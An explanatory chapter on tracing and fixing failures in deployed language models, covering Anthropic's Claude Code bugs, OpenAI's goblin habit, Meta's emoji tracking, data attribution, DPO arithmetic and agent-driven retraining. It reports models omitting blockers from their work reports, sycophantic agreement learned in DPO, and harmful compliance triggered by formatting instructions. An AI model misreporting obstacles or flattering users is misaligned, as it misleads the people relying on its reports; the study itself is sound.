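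Two unrelated experiments made this bug hard to reproduce. One affected only Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week. Anthropic later gave the faulty code changes to two of its models for review. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it also had the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

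Anthropic added the length limit to make Opus 4.7 less wordy. It capped text between tool calls at 25 words and final responses at 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, a method called ablation. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit. Anthropic says the limit was harmful in combination with other prompt changes, much as the weights and prompt were in the example above.

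A drop of 3% is easy to miss. If a model passes 70% of tasks, detecting a fall of three percentage points with 80% probability takes about 3,800 tasks per version, though fewer are enough if both versions attempt the same tasks. A team that runs many evaluations will also see some drops by chance. Anthropic doesn't give the size of its evaluation, but chance is a less likely explanation because two models showed the drop.

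The faults looked like a general decline because each affected different people at different times. Someone who opened a new session for every task would have noticed only the lower effort, while someone who returned to a half-finished task after lunch would also have noticed the forgetfulness. These two faults overlapped for 12 days, and Anthropic added the length limit six days after fixing the deletion bug. A graph of all complaints might have shown a long, uneven rise with no clear start. The earliest reports were also hard to distinguish from the normal variation in users' feedback.

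Each fault got past the evaluations for a different reason. The evaluations had measured the loss in quality from lower effort, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind. The deletion bug appeared only after an hour's pause in a session, which few automated tests are likely to include. The tests run before the length limit was released did not include the one that later showed the drop. More tests of the same kind would have helped only with the length limit. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact public version and to run broad evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt.

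### Faults in the serving software

The faults that Anthropic disclosed in September 2025 were in the software that runs the model, so they affected the API as well. One was the routing fault that at first sent 0.8% of requests for Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread requests among servers made this much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. By then, another fault was putting Thai and Chinese characters into English answers.

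The remaining fault sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. Anthropic had first seen this symptom in December 2024, when parts of the calculation ran at different levels of numerical precision and could rank different tokens highest. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround, not knowing that it had also been hiding a fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. That method gave completely wrong results, but only for some model configurations and some batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together). Turning on debugging tools could also change the outcome. An engineer who replayed one user's trace by itself might never have seen the failure.

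Anthropic's usual tests missed these problems partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. Comparing platforms would have helped, since misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

One real bug may not explain every complaint. On 9 September, Anthropic announced in *Model output quality* (2025), a series of public status notices, that it had fixed two bugs but was still investigating reports about Opus 4.1. Three days later, it added that one of those bugs had also affected Opus 3. After a repair, a team should therefore check separately for each model and product that the failure rate has returned to normal.

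### Goblins

If a failure persists when the surrounding system is working properly, the team has to look at training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a search. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to count its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the count. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

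OpenAI wasn't much concerned until GPT-5.4, when mentions of the creatures became even more common. This time it split the traffic by personality, a setting that lets users choose ChatGPT's tone. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. If goblins had simply become popular on the internet, the mentions would have been spread more evenly. But this figure alone doesn't prove that training was at fault, because the Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language, and people who choose that personality may talk more about fantasy games.

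OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses from RL that mentioned goblins or gremlins with responses to the same task that didn't. The reward for sounding Nerdy tended to give the responses with creatures higher scores in 76.2% of the datasets examined. This comparison rules out differences between tasks, but a response that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and rescoring the response would show whether the word itself mattered. OpenAI doesn't report doing this or say how large the differences in score were.

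The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, yet the model also mentioned goblins without it. OpenAI tracked these mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. It concluded that the habit had spread from responses with the prompt to those without it. That is plausible, because the same weights produce both, but another reward that favoured whimsical metaphors regardless of the prompt would also have made the two rise together.

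Reused data may have strengthened the habit, since a tic rewarded in one round of training can appear in the model-written SFT examples used in the next. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's SFT data and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins, as well as suspiciously frequent mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The search did not establish how much these examples changed the model.

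All of these findings are correlations. The post doesn't report a controlled experiment in which OpenAI trained two copies of a model from the same starting point, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, and counted the goblins in each. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy personality. This fits OpenAI's account of a habit passed on through the data, but it would also fit a cause that OpenAI hadn't found. In the meantime, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress mentions of creatures.

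OpenAI's explanation is probably right, since the company identified a reward that favoured the words and a way they could spread. That was reason enough to drop the reward, which was for a personality the company was retiring anyway. A retraining experiment would be more useful for a serious failure, such as the flattery that followed a change to GPT-4o's rewards, or for a failure whose fix might make the model worse at something else.

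### Style features and the emoji experiment

OpenAI found the bias in the reward only after mentions of goblins had spread. Meta tries to catch such habits earlier by measuring style in its training data. Nie and colleagues track "artifact features", which are properties of a response that a program can measure, such as whether it contains "I feel like" or how many emojis it has. They compare each feature between the chosen and rejected responses in their preference pairs, and between the responses that rejection sampling kept and discarded.

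Suppose 40% of chosen responses contain an emoji but only 25% of rejected ones do. If emojis occur independently in the two responses, 30% of pairs have one only in the chosen response (0.40 × 0.75) and 15% only in the rejected response (0.60 × 0.25). When just one response has an emoji, it is the preferred one two times out of three. A reward model can learn to do well on such pairs by giving higher scores to responses with emojis, though the annotators may only prefer warm replies that happen to contain them. Meta filters out some of its generated pairs in which the two responses differ too much in length or number of emojis.

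When a habit becomes more frequent during RL, the reward model is an obvious possible cause. Nie and colleagues tested this by deleting every emoji from the text before the reward model scored it. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of RL. They concluded that the chatbot had copied the style of earlier turns in the conversations used as prompts, and that fixing the reward model is not enough if the prompts are full of emojis.

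The experiment shows that the reward model wasn't responding to the emojis themselves. It is weaker evidence that copying caused the rise, because if the reward model gave excited replies higher scores, and excited replies tend to contain emojis, the number of emojis would have risen even though the reward model's input contained none. Copying alone also doesn't explain why the chatbot used more emojis at the end of training than at the start, since it was answering the same kind of prompts. Training a second copy of the chatbot on prompts without emojis would test the copying explanation directly, but Nie and colleagues report no such run.

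Emojis also became much more common in versions 11 and 12 of Meta's deployed model. The team then changed its annotation guidelines and its mix of training data, and emoji use fell. But the share of responses with emojis was more than three times as high in version 15 as in version 1.

### Searching for the training examples responsible

Style tracking works only for features someone has thought to measure. Training-data attribution instead starts from the bad responses and looks for the training examples that made them likely.

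The simplest method is a text search, like OpenAI's search for goblins. BM25, a common search formula, ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives more weight to rare words. It is fast and easy to check but of little use for a failure such as flattery, which has no fixed vocabulary.

Influence functions estimate what would happen if the team removed one training example and trained the model again. Doing this for every example would take as many training runs as there are examples. The estimate uses the finished model instead:

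influence of *z* on *r* = ∇L(*r*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

Here *z* is a training example and *r* is the response the team wants to explain. L is the loss, which is high when the model assigns a text low probability. The gradient ∇L shows how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. If *z* and *r* have similar gradients, training on *z* also makes *r* more likely. H, the Hessian, describes how the loss curves, and the formula uses it to estimate how far the weights would move if *z* were missing. A large positive result means that *r* would be less likely without *z*.

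For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have 49 quintillion entries, so every practical method uses an approximation. The formula also assumes that training has reached a point where no small change to the weights would reduce the loss, which is rarely true of language models.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested three approximations on small models for which they knew the cause. They trained one model on text that included sentences with a given grammatical pattern, and another on the same text with all such sentences they could find removed. They kept the test cases that only the first model got right. For each, they counted how many of the ten training sentences with the highest influence scores contained the pattern.

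The best method did well on the pattern in "there are few cars", where up to 86% of the top sentences had the right pattern. The figure was at most 51% for two other patterns and 30% for reflexives such as "the boy hurt himself". BM25 scored 100% on reflexives, presumably because it could match the word "himself". For facts, such as Paris being the capital of France, the figure was at most 35%. In a model trained on Wikipedia, about two-thirds of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names in the fact.

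Many of the misses were related to the pattern. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself", so a low score doesn't always mean the method was wrong. But these scores came from comparing a correct sentence with an incorrect twin, and a team seldom has such a twin for a chatbot's reply. Without the twin, the ranking was inadequate for two of the four patterns. The largest models had learned from only 5.6 billion tokens, and it is unclear whether the results hold for much larger models.

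### Internal features

Influence functions tend to find examples that resemble the query on the surface. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by starting from a trait, such as sycophancy, instead of a particular response. They look for the trait in the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text.

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activation space that represents a trait. To compute one, a team collects responses that show the trait and responses that don't, averages the activations for each group, and subtracts one average from the other. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), software can extract such a vector from just a written description of the trait. Teams can use it to monitor a model or to suppress the trait without retraining.

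Kowal and colleagues use the same vector to rank training examples. For each prompt, they compare the activations for the response in the training data with those for the response the model would have written on its own. If the difference points along the vector, training on the example should strengthen the trait. Processing 1,000 examples took 142 seconds with this method and 1,161 seconds with influence functions. A cruder version that skips the model's own response took 57 seconds. In many of their tests, both vector methods found the examples behind a trait about as well as influence functions did.

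Unlike a persona vector, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require someone to name the trait first. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active for any given text. People or models then work out what each feature represents by reading the texts that activate it. A team can group training examples by their features to see what an attribution method has picked up. In one comparison, *Concept Influence* found that ordinary influence functions had highlighted groups about legal frameworks and tax simply because the prompt contained legal and tax terms.

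*Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, adapts persona vectors to preference pairs. DPO had made OLMo 2 7B, an open model with published training data, comply with some harmful requests it had refused after SFT when they included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Goodfire averaged the difference in activations between the responses to these prompts before and after DPO, then ranked preference pairs by how closely the difference between their chosen and rejected responses matched that direction. In the highest-ranked pairs, the chosen response complied and the rejected one refused.

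Goodfire then removed the top 30,000 of the 378,000 pairs and repeated the DPO training, which reduced harmful responses by 63%. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels on those pairs instead reduced harmful responses by 78%, but slightly lowered mathematics performance. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for an LLM judge. Unlike OpenAI's work on the goblins, this was a controlled retraining, so it shows that those pairs caused much of the behaviour.

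### When removing the suspects changes nothing

Attribution methods can look better than they are if nobody checks them by retraining the model. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes two kinds of test, one of whether a method predicts how retrained models behave and one of whether it ranks known supporting examples first. Benchmarks give conflicting results, and the reason is hard to identify because they differ in several ways at once. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effect of removing or reweighting the data.

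Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, retrained a chatbot to see whether four attribution methods had found the cause of its habits. They first checked the methods on a case with a known answer. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model give harmful answers on other subjects too, with 6,000 harmless conversations. Each method then chose 6,000 examples to remove:

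| Method | Share of risky examples removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50% | 13.9% |
| Influence functions | 71% | 12.2% |
| Change in activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Trained probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| LLM judge | 97% | 0.0% |

The probe is a classifier that looks for the trait in the model's activations. Influence functions removed slightly more of the risky examples than the method based on changes in activations, but left twice as many harmful answers. Counting how many planted examples a method finds is therefore a poor substitute for retraining.

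Rosser and Lee then studied habits that a version of OLMo 3 had picked up from about 25,000 ordinary SFT examples, including using bold type, presenting both sides of every question and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each method, they removed the 10% of examples it ranked highest, and later 25%, and retrained the model. For most habits, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet removing 10% of the data didn't make the model say it less. Deleting the bold marks from the training data didn't reduce bold type either. Refusing harmful requests was the only habit the team could reliably remove, and Goodfire's success also concerned refusals.

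One explanation is that OLMo 3 already had these habits, because it had seen instructions and reasoning examples before SFT began. SFT may have made it behave more consistently like an assistant, including the habits that go with that role. Training on coding problems alone brought out most of the same habits, which supports this explanation. Filtering worked somewhat better when Rosser and Lee started from an earlier version of the model. They used a small sample of the data and trained only a small set of added weights, so full-scale training may give different results.

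A cause can also be spread too thinly across the training data for any method to pick out individual examples. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often OLMo 3 7B gave a correct answer and then abandoned it when the user objected. The rate was 12% after SFT and 32% after DPO, so they retrained the model on different parts of the DPO data. They traced most of the rise to pairs in which Qwen3-32B had written every chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one. The large model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one.

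Training on those pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% when the labels were reversed. This is strong evidence that the choice of models caused the sycophancy. Hardly any of the pairs showed a user disputing an answer, so inspecting them one by one would not have revealed any to remove. Blank and colleagues also tried Goodfire's method, but removing up to 60,000 of the highest-ranked pairs did not reduce the sycophancy.

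Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes a way to test whether particular training examples cause a failure. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes doubted that the year was really 2026. Google DeepMind trained the base model on 10,000 prompts and varied which model had written the responses. The doubt persisted with responses from a larger Gemini model but not with responses from other companies' models. The researchers then identified the 734 prompts for which a response mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's responses to those prompts with another model's removed the doubt, while dropping the prompts had almost no effect. The remaining Gemini responses were apparently enough to produce the doubt when nothing in the data contradicted it. A team that only deleted the suspect examples would have wrongly concluded that they didn't contribute to the failure.

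## Turning a diagnosis into a training change

A diagnosis narrows the choice of remedy but does not settle it. If a reward model scores English replies to Hindi prompts above Hindi ones, the lasting remedy is to correct the reward model and retrain the chatbot. That can take weeks, during which Hindi speakers keep getting English replies, so teams often apply a quick remedy before the lasting one.

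### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | Usual speed | Reach | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back to the previous version | Hours | All users of the new version | Loses the update's improvements |
| Patch the system prompt | Hours to days | Products that use that prompt | May change answers to unrelated requests |
| Filter outputs | Days | Replies the filter recognizes | Blocks some good replies |
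| Add SFT examples | Days to weeks | Every product built on the weights | May teach incidental features of the examples |
| Add preference pairs | Days to weeks | Every product built on the weights | May make good replies less likely along with bad ones |
| Change the reward | Weeks | Potentially all of the model's behaviour | May encourage new habits that happen to score well |

The times are rough and assume that the company already has annotators and working training software.

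A rollback is usually the safest choice when an update caused the failure, because the team knows how the old version behaves. It can't help with a failure that every earlier version shares.

A prompt patch can work quickly if the model is already able to do what the team wants. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two of the company's alignment tests, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Someone who asks for a sales summary and isn't told that March's file was missing may pass on the wrong total. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions in Codex by adding instructions to its prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists these omissions under "Blocker Deception", though a trace shows only the omission, not whether the model meant to mislead anyone.

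The patch applies only in Codex. A developer who calls the same model through the API with a different system prompt still gets the original behaviour. New instructions can also interfere with old ones, as Anthropic found when a length limit in Claude Code's prompt made its code worse. But a successful patch suggests that the model has the necessary ability and that the next round of training only has to make the behaviour a default.

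Filters suit rare, dangerous failures, for which blocking a few good replies is acceptable. They are a poor fix for common but mild failures. If a cooking chatbot repeats a recipe in 5% of conversations, blocking those replies would annoy users more than the repetition does.

The choice between the three training remedies depends largely on what the model already does. If it never gives a good reply to some kind of request, it needs examples to imitate. If it gives good replies some of the time, preference pairs or RL can make them more frequent. If the reward favours the failure, the team has to correct the reward too, as Meta did for Hindi.

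### From a failure type to a dataset

Suppose the cooking team has decided to stop its chatbot from ignoring users' allergies. The team starts by writing down the behaviour it wants: "If a user has mentioned an allergy, recipes for that person leave out the allergen. If the dish depends on it, the chatbot says so and offers a substitute." Without the second sentence, some annotators would refuse to give a satay recipe, others would leave out the peanuts without comment, and the model would learn a mixture of the two.

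The team then takes conversations that contain the failure, cuts each one just before the bad reply and writes a better reply. The rewrite should change as little as possible. If the original reply gave a user with a peanut allergy a friendly recipe with peanut sauce, and the rewrite is a curt warning, training may make the chatbot curt. The rewrite must also use only information the chatbot had at that point. If the user mentioned the allergy only afterwards, the original reply was not a failure of this type.

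A dataset made up only of these corrections would teach the model to avoid nuts whenever anyone has mentioned them. The team therefore adds near cases in which the old behaviour was right. Engineers often call these hard negatives:

| Conversation | Target reply | Role in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| User can't eat nuts and later asks for satay | Satay with a sunflower-seed sauce | Corrected failure |
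| User ruled out nuts for a guest, who has since left, and asks for an almond cake | A recipe for almond cake | Near case |
| User is allergic to shellfish and asks for a walnut salad | A recipe with walnuts | Near case |
| User asks how long to boil eggs | The time in minutes | Older data |

The older data is there because training on a narrow set of examples changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks. Researchers call the resulting loss of ability catastrophic forgetting. Replaying some earlier training examples reduces it but may not prevent it. Nie and colleagues mixed Llama 3.1's post-training data into both SFT and DPO to preserve general ability. Even so, version 7 of Meta's chatbot scored lower than the Llama model on tests of hard mathematics problems (50.5% compared with 68.0%) and basic programming (66.6% compared with 86.0%), though that loss may be acceptable for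 a social chatbot.

*Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) suggests proportions for such a dataset. Its automated system for improving small language models aims for 40–60% correct or corrected examples, 25–35% hard negatives and 10–20% replayed data. In a set of 300, that might mean 150, 100 and 50. The system uses more corrected examples if the model misses cases it should catch, and more hard negatives if it gives false positives.

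The dataset can be small. When Pioneer Agent trained a model to summarize dialogues, 500 selected examples worked better than a random set of over 2,000. That model had only 8 billion parameters and a narrow task, so a general chatbot may need more examples.

Deleting bad examples from the old training data requires no writing, but it can leave the failure in place, as Google DeepMind found with the model that doubted the year. Corrective examples show the model what to do instead. The team should also keep some of the failing conversations out of training so it can later test the model on unseen cases.

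### The arithmetic of a preference pair

The loss is the number that training tries to reduce. For preference pairs, it usually comes from a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by comparing them two at a time. A reward model trained this way has the loss

L = −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₊) − *r*(*x*, *y*₋))

Here *x* is everything the chatbot reads before it replies. For Meta's characters, that is the system prompt, the character's description and the conversation so far. The preferred reply is *y*₊ and the rejected one is *y*₋. The reward model gives each reply a score, *r*. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) turns the difference between the scores into a probability that an annotator would prefer *y*₊. The logarithm, log, is natural.

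Suppose a user with a nut allergy asks for satay. The annotator prefers the version with sunflower seeds, but the reward model scores it 0.5 and the peanut version 1.3. The difference is −0.8, so the model assigns a probability of 31% to the annotator's choice, and the loss is 1.17. If training changes the scores to 1.2 and 0.4, the probability rises to 69% and the loss falls to 0.37.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to every score for this conversation would not change the loss, so a score of 1.2 in one conversation may not mean the same as 1.2 in another. This is a problem when a team uses the scores to compare replies to different prompts.

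DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same formula but gets the scores from the chatbot itself:

L = −log σ(β × [log(π(*y*₊|*x*) / π₀(*y*₊|*x*)) − log(π(*y*₋|*x*) / π₀(*y*₋|*x*))])

The chatbot in training gives a reply the probability π(*y*|*x*), and a fixed earlier copy of it gives the same reply the probability π₀(*y*|*x*). Each fraction therefore measures how much more or less likely training has made that reply. The team chooses β, often around 0.1. The probability of a whole reply is tiny, because it is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, so engineers work with its logarithm:

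| | Before training | A good result | A bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability, sunflower version | −42 | −41 | −44 |
| Log probability, peanut version | −40 | −45 | −48 |
| Loss with β = 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Before training, the model and its copy are identical, so both fractions are 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. The peanut version is about seven times (*e*²) as likely as the sunflower version. In the good result, the log probability of the preferred sunflower version has risen by 1 and that of the rejected peanut version has fallen by 5. The difference is 6, and multiplying it by β gives 0.6. Since σ(0.6) = 0.65, the loss is 0.44. The sunflower version is now about 55 times as likely as the peanut version.

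The bad result has the same loss, since −2 minus −8 is also 6. But the model is now about a seventh as likely to give the sunflower version as it was before training. The lost probability has gone to replies outside the pair, and some of those may be worse than both replies in it. A falling loss doesn't guarantee that the model has learned the preferred reply, so a team should track that reply's probability separately.

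A larger β keeps the model closer to its earlier copy. With β = 0.5, the same probabilities would give a loss of 0.05, so further training would change the model very little.

### How Meta builds its training data

Nie and colleagues combined six sources of examples for SFT. Two came from rejection sampling, one using chats from Meta's internal tool and the other using live traffic. The rest were safety data, examples of abilities such as search and image generation, examples aimed at particular failure modes, and the SFT data from Llama 3.1. Repairs such as the one for Hindi enter the training through the examples aimed at failure modes.

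In Meta's rejection sampling, the software picks the most suitable model for each prompt from a group of candidates, which includes versions with 405 billion weights as well as the 70-billion size that Meta deploys. That model writes several replies, and the one the reward model scores highest becomes a training example if its score reaches a set threshold. Otherwise, the software skips the prompt. This lets the deployed model learn from a larger one that would cost too much to run for every user.

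Sampling more replies to a prompt makes a good one more likely to appear. If a model accounts for a user's peanut allergy in 10% of its replies, four replies have a 34% chance of including at least one that does, and 16 replies have an 81% chance. The extra replies help only if the reward model scores the ones that avoid peanuts above the ones that suggest peanut sauce.

The threshold keeps bad replies out of the training data, but it also removes the prompts on which every attempt was bad, and those are often the ones that most need correcting. People can write replies for them instead. A fixed threshold is also a weak filter because scores for different prompts aren't comparable. At Meta, longer conversations tend to score lower, so a single threshold could exclude many of them even if the replies were good. The team limits the mix of conversation lengths earlier, when it selects prompts.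 Setting separate thresholds for short and long conversations would be a simple correction.

For image generation, Meta kept only examples where several reviewers agreed that a picture suited that moment in the conversation and that the instructions to the image model reflected what the user and character had said. This standard is much stricter than the one for ordinary preference pairs, where conflicting labels did little harm.

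After SFT, Meta runs DPO on a small set of pairs that cover safety, image generation and Llama 3.1's general preferences. Nie and colleagues treat this stage as "a small patch for urgent safety and style fixes." The pairs may not include the current model's mistakes, but that matters less than speed in an urgent repair. The team uses RL for the larger job of increasing engagement.

### Pioneer Agent's repair of an intent classifier

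Much of this work is reading failures and writing examples, which language models can now do. Atreja and colleagues at Fastino Labs had Claude Sonnet 4.6 run the whole process for small, specialized models. Their clearest case is an intent classifier, a program that sorts requests by what the user wants so that other software can act on them. The researchers tested a classifier with 30 possible intents on 2,999 requests from CLINC150, a public dataset. It got 453 wrong, an accuracy of 84.9%.

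The agent first searched the records of these failures and grouped them by the intents the classifier had confused. Questions about a flight's status often begin with "how long", and the classifier labelled 39 of the 40 failures in that group as questions about the time. It confused requests to change the language with requests for a translation 25 times in each direction. It also labelled "I have no clue", which is an answer meaning "maybe" in CLINC150, as a request for a fun fact.

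The system then separates failures that training can fix from those with another cause, such as a badly written prompt. Before writing any training data, it tests each suspected weakness by sending the deployed model new requests of the same kind. It also checks what data the model has already been trained on. It always retrains from the original base model, so if a new dataset makes the model worse, the team can go back to the old one without separating the effects of several rounds of training.

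The agent wrote 1,254 examples for the intent classifier, including corrected failures and hard negatives for each confused pair, such as a request to change the language worded like a request for a translation. Retraining on these examples fixed 450 of the 453 failures. One of the remaining three was an error in the benchmark, which labelled "tell me about today weather" as a question about how long a replacement bank card would take. Another was an unusually phrased request for time off, and the last could reasonably have had either of two labels.

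The agent added 17 examples aimed at the two real errors and trained again. Accuracy fell from 99.3% to 98.5%, so the agent restored the previous version. The drop amounts to about four more errors on 453 requests, which could be ordinary variation between training runs. Restoring the earlier version was still sensible because the extra examples had produced no measurable benefit. The complete run took an hour and cost about $3.48.

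Atreja and colleagues report a rise from 84.9% to 99.3%, but the first figure covers all 2,999 requests and the second covers only the 453 failures. The training data also included corrected versions of those failures, so the result mainly shows that the classifier learned its corrections and gives little evidence about new requests. The researchers also checked for regressions on 198 requests that the old model had answered correctly, and the new one got 197 right. That is encouraging, but one error in 198 is consistent with a true error rate as high as 2.8%, or about 70 new failures among the 2,546 requests the old model had got right.

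The agent doesn't always conclude that the training data is the problem. A model that picked out names of people, places and organizations had produced 11,367 false detections and missed only 1,890 names. The agent wrote many examples with no names in them, switched to a larger model and raised the confidence threshold for a detection from the usual 0.5 to 0.99. The F1 score, which combines false detections and misses, rose from 0.345 to 0.810. Raising the threshold needs no training, so a team could try that first.

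Atreja and colleagues also simulated deployments in which the corrupted share of the logged examples grew to 40%. In one example, someone had changed "bought" to "didn't buy" in a mathematics problem but left the old answer in place. Pioneer Agent discarded such examples and kept those with harmless noise, such as typos. On school mathematics problems, its accuracy rose from 75.9% to 81.2% as the logs accumulated, while the accuracy of a model retrained on all the examples fell from 71.6% to 64.7%.

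Much of that gap came from bad labels. In a separate comparison where every method received correct labels, Pioneer Agent scored 72.2%, training on clean data alone 71.2%, and training on everything 64.4%. The difference between the top two scores is about six of the 572 test questions, which could easily be chance. For most teams, then, the first priority should be keeping corrupted examples out of the training data.

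### CARE's repair of customer-service conversations

A conversation is harder to repair than a single label because a wrong turn affects everything after it. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the food-delivery service Keeta improved a customer-service model while using it. Keeta wanted to replace GPT-5.4 with its own 31-billion-parameter model, which would be faster and cheaper to run. It first trained the model on past conversations, then corrected it over five rounds using the model's own failures.

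The company inspects live conversations continuously. An outside frontier model ranks them by how suspicious they look, without seeing which chatbot wrote them or how earlier checks scored them. Close analysis is expensive, so only some conversations receive it, including the most suspicious, borderline ones and a few that looked harmless but may reveal new kinds of failure. A model then writes a case for each, citing evidence, and an independent reviewer challenges it. A dissatisfied customer or a long conversation isn't enough to confirm a failure. If the evidence is unclear, the verdict is "inconclusive" and the conversation doesn't become a training example.

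Next, the team assigns each confirmed failure to a cause. Where possible, the system replays the conversation, changing the model, the instructions and the tools one at a time. If the written procedure was ambiguous, its owner revises it. If a tool returned bad data, engineers repair the tool, and if the inspection was wrong, the team discards the label. Only failures of the model lead to training. If the team also trained on tool failures, the chatbot might learn to work around a broken refund tool and then behave oddly once someone had fixed the tool.

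When the model caused a failure, the system finds the first wrong decision and cuts the conversation there. One model proposes the smallest change that would correct the decision, and another checks it. The repair must follow the company's rules at the time and can't use information that became available later. Suppose a tool reported only that a courier had not picked up an order, but the chatbot told the customer that the restaurant was still preparing the food. The repair may remove that claim, but it may not replace it with the order's true status if the chatbot could not have known it.

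Jiang and colleagues tried three ways of learning from these repairs. Training collapsed when they used SFT on the repaired replies. The chatbot trained with DPO on pairs of bad and repaired replies learned to hand customers to a human immediately, and it passed only 15.1% of simulated cases. This is consistent with the bad result in the satay example, where probability moves to a reply in neither half of the pair, but the cause may have been different.

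The third method, on-policy self-distillation, kept simulated accuracy at 94.1%. The chatbot writes a new reply at the point where it went wrong. A frozen copy of the same model processes that reply with the diagnosis and the repair added to its instructions. At each position in the reply, both models assign probabilities to the next token. After "The courier has", the chatbot might give "collected" 60% and "not" 30%, while the copy gives "not" 85%. Training moves the chatbot's probabilities towards the copy's, using the copy's 32 most likely tokens. The chatbot never receives the diagnosis, so it has to learn to make the better decision from the conversation alone.

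The comparison used a small set of repairs. Meta mixes its corrections into a much larger SFT dataset and reports no such collapse, so SFT may be less fragile than it appeared in the comparison.

Before release, each candidate handles simulated customers under the latest company rules, and the inspection system checks those conversations. The candidate must score at least as well as the deployed model, do well enough in a live comparison with GPT-5.4, and get a person's approval. Training and test cases come from separate sources.

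Over the five rounds, the share of simulated conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4. Accuracy on the simulated tasks rose only from 93.0% to 94.1%, still below GPT-5.4's. These results are compatible because a chatbot can complete a refund and still tell the customer something false.

The 1.97% is a lower limit, since inconclusive cases and those the system never examined closely don't count as failures. The failures that the model trained on also came from the same inspection method, so part of the improvement may reflect learning what the inspectors look for. The live results are more independent of that method. Customer satisfaction went from 4.6 percentage points below GPT-5.4's to 1.7 points above it. The model also replied faster, and fully replacing GPT-5.4 lowered the cost per service order by 70.5%.

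CARE still depends on a separate frontier model to find the failures and write the repairs. Jiang and colleagues chose this design because a model that judged its own conversations could reinforce its own mistakes.

### Choosing rewards and prompts for reinforcement learning

RL can improve behaviour for which nobody has written an ideal reply, but it needs a reward model that still matches what annotators want. Nie and colleagues found that reward models lose accuracy quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 correctly predicted 57.5% of annotators' choices on conversations from that December, and only 51.3%, close to chance, of the choices annotators made while chatting with a character themselves. A reward model also trained on the newer data scored 74.2% and 66.9% respectively. A team that changes its chatbot every few weeks therefore has to keep collecting preference pairs.

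Meta's later versions used a form of RL called GRPO. The model writes several replies to the same prompt, and the reward model scores them. Standard GRPO then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four replies score 1, 1, 3 and 3, the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so training makes the last two more likely and the first two less likely. If all four score 1, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from them.

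This arithmetic helps explain why Nie and colleagues prefer prompts whose replies vary in score to prompts whose replies score badly on average. If the scores vary widely, some of the model's replies are much better than others, and RL can make the better ones more common. A wide spread also reduces the effect of noise, because when scores are nearly equal, dividing by a tiny standard deviation magnifies differences that may mean nothing.

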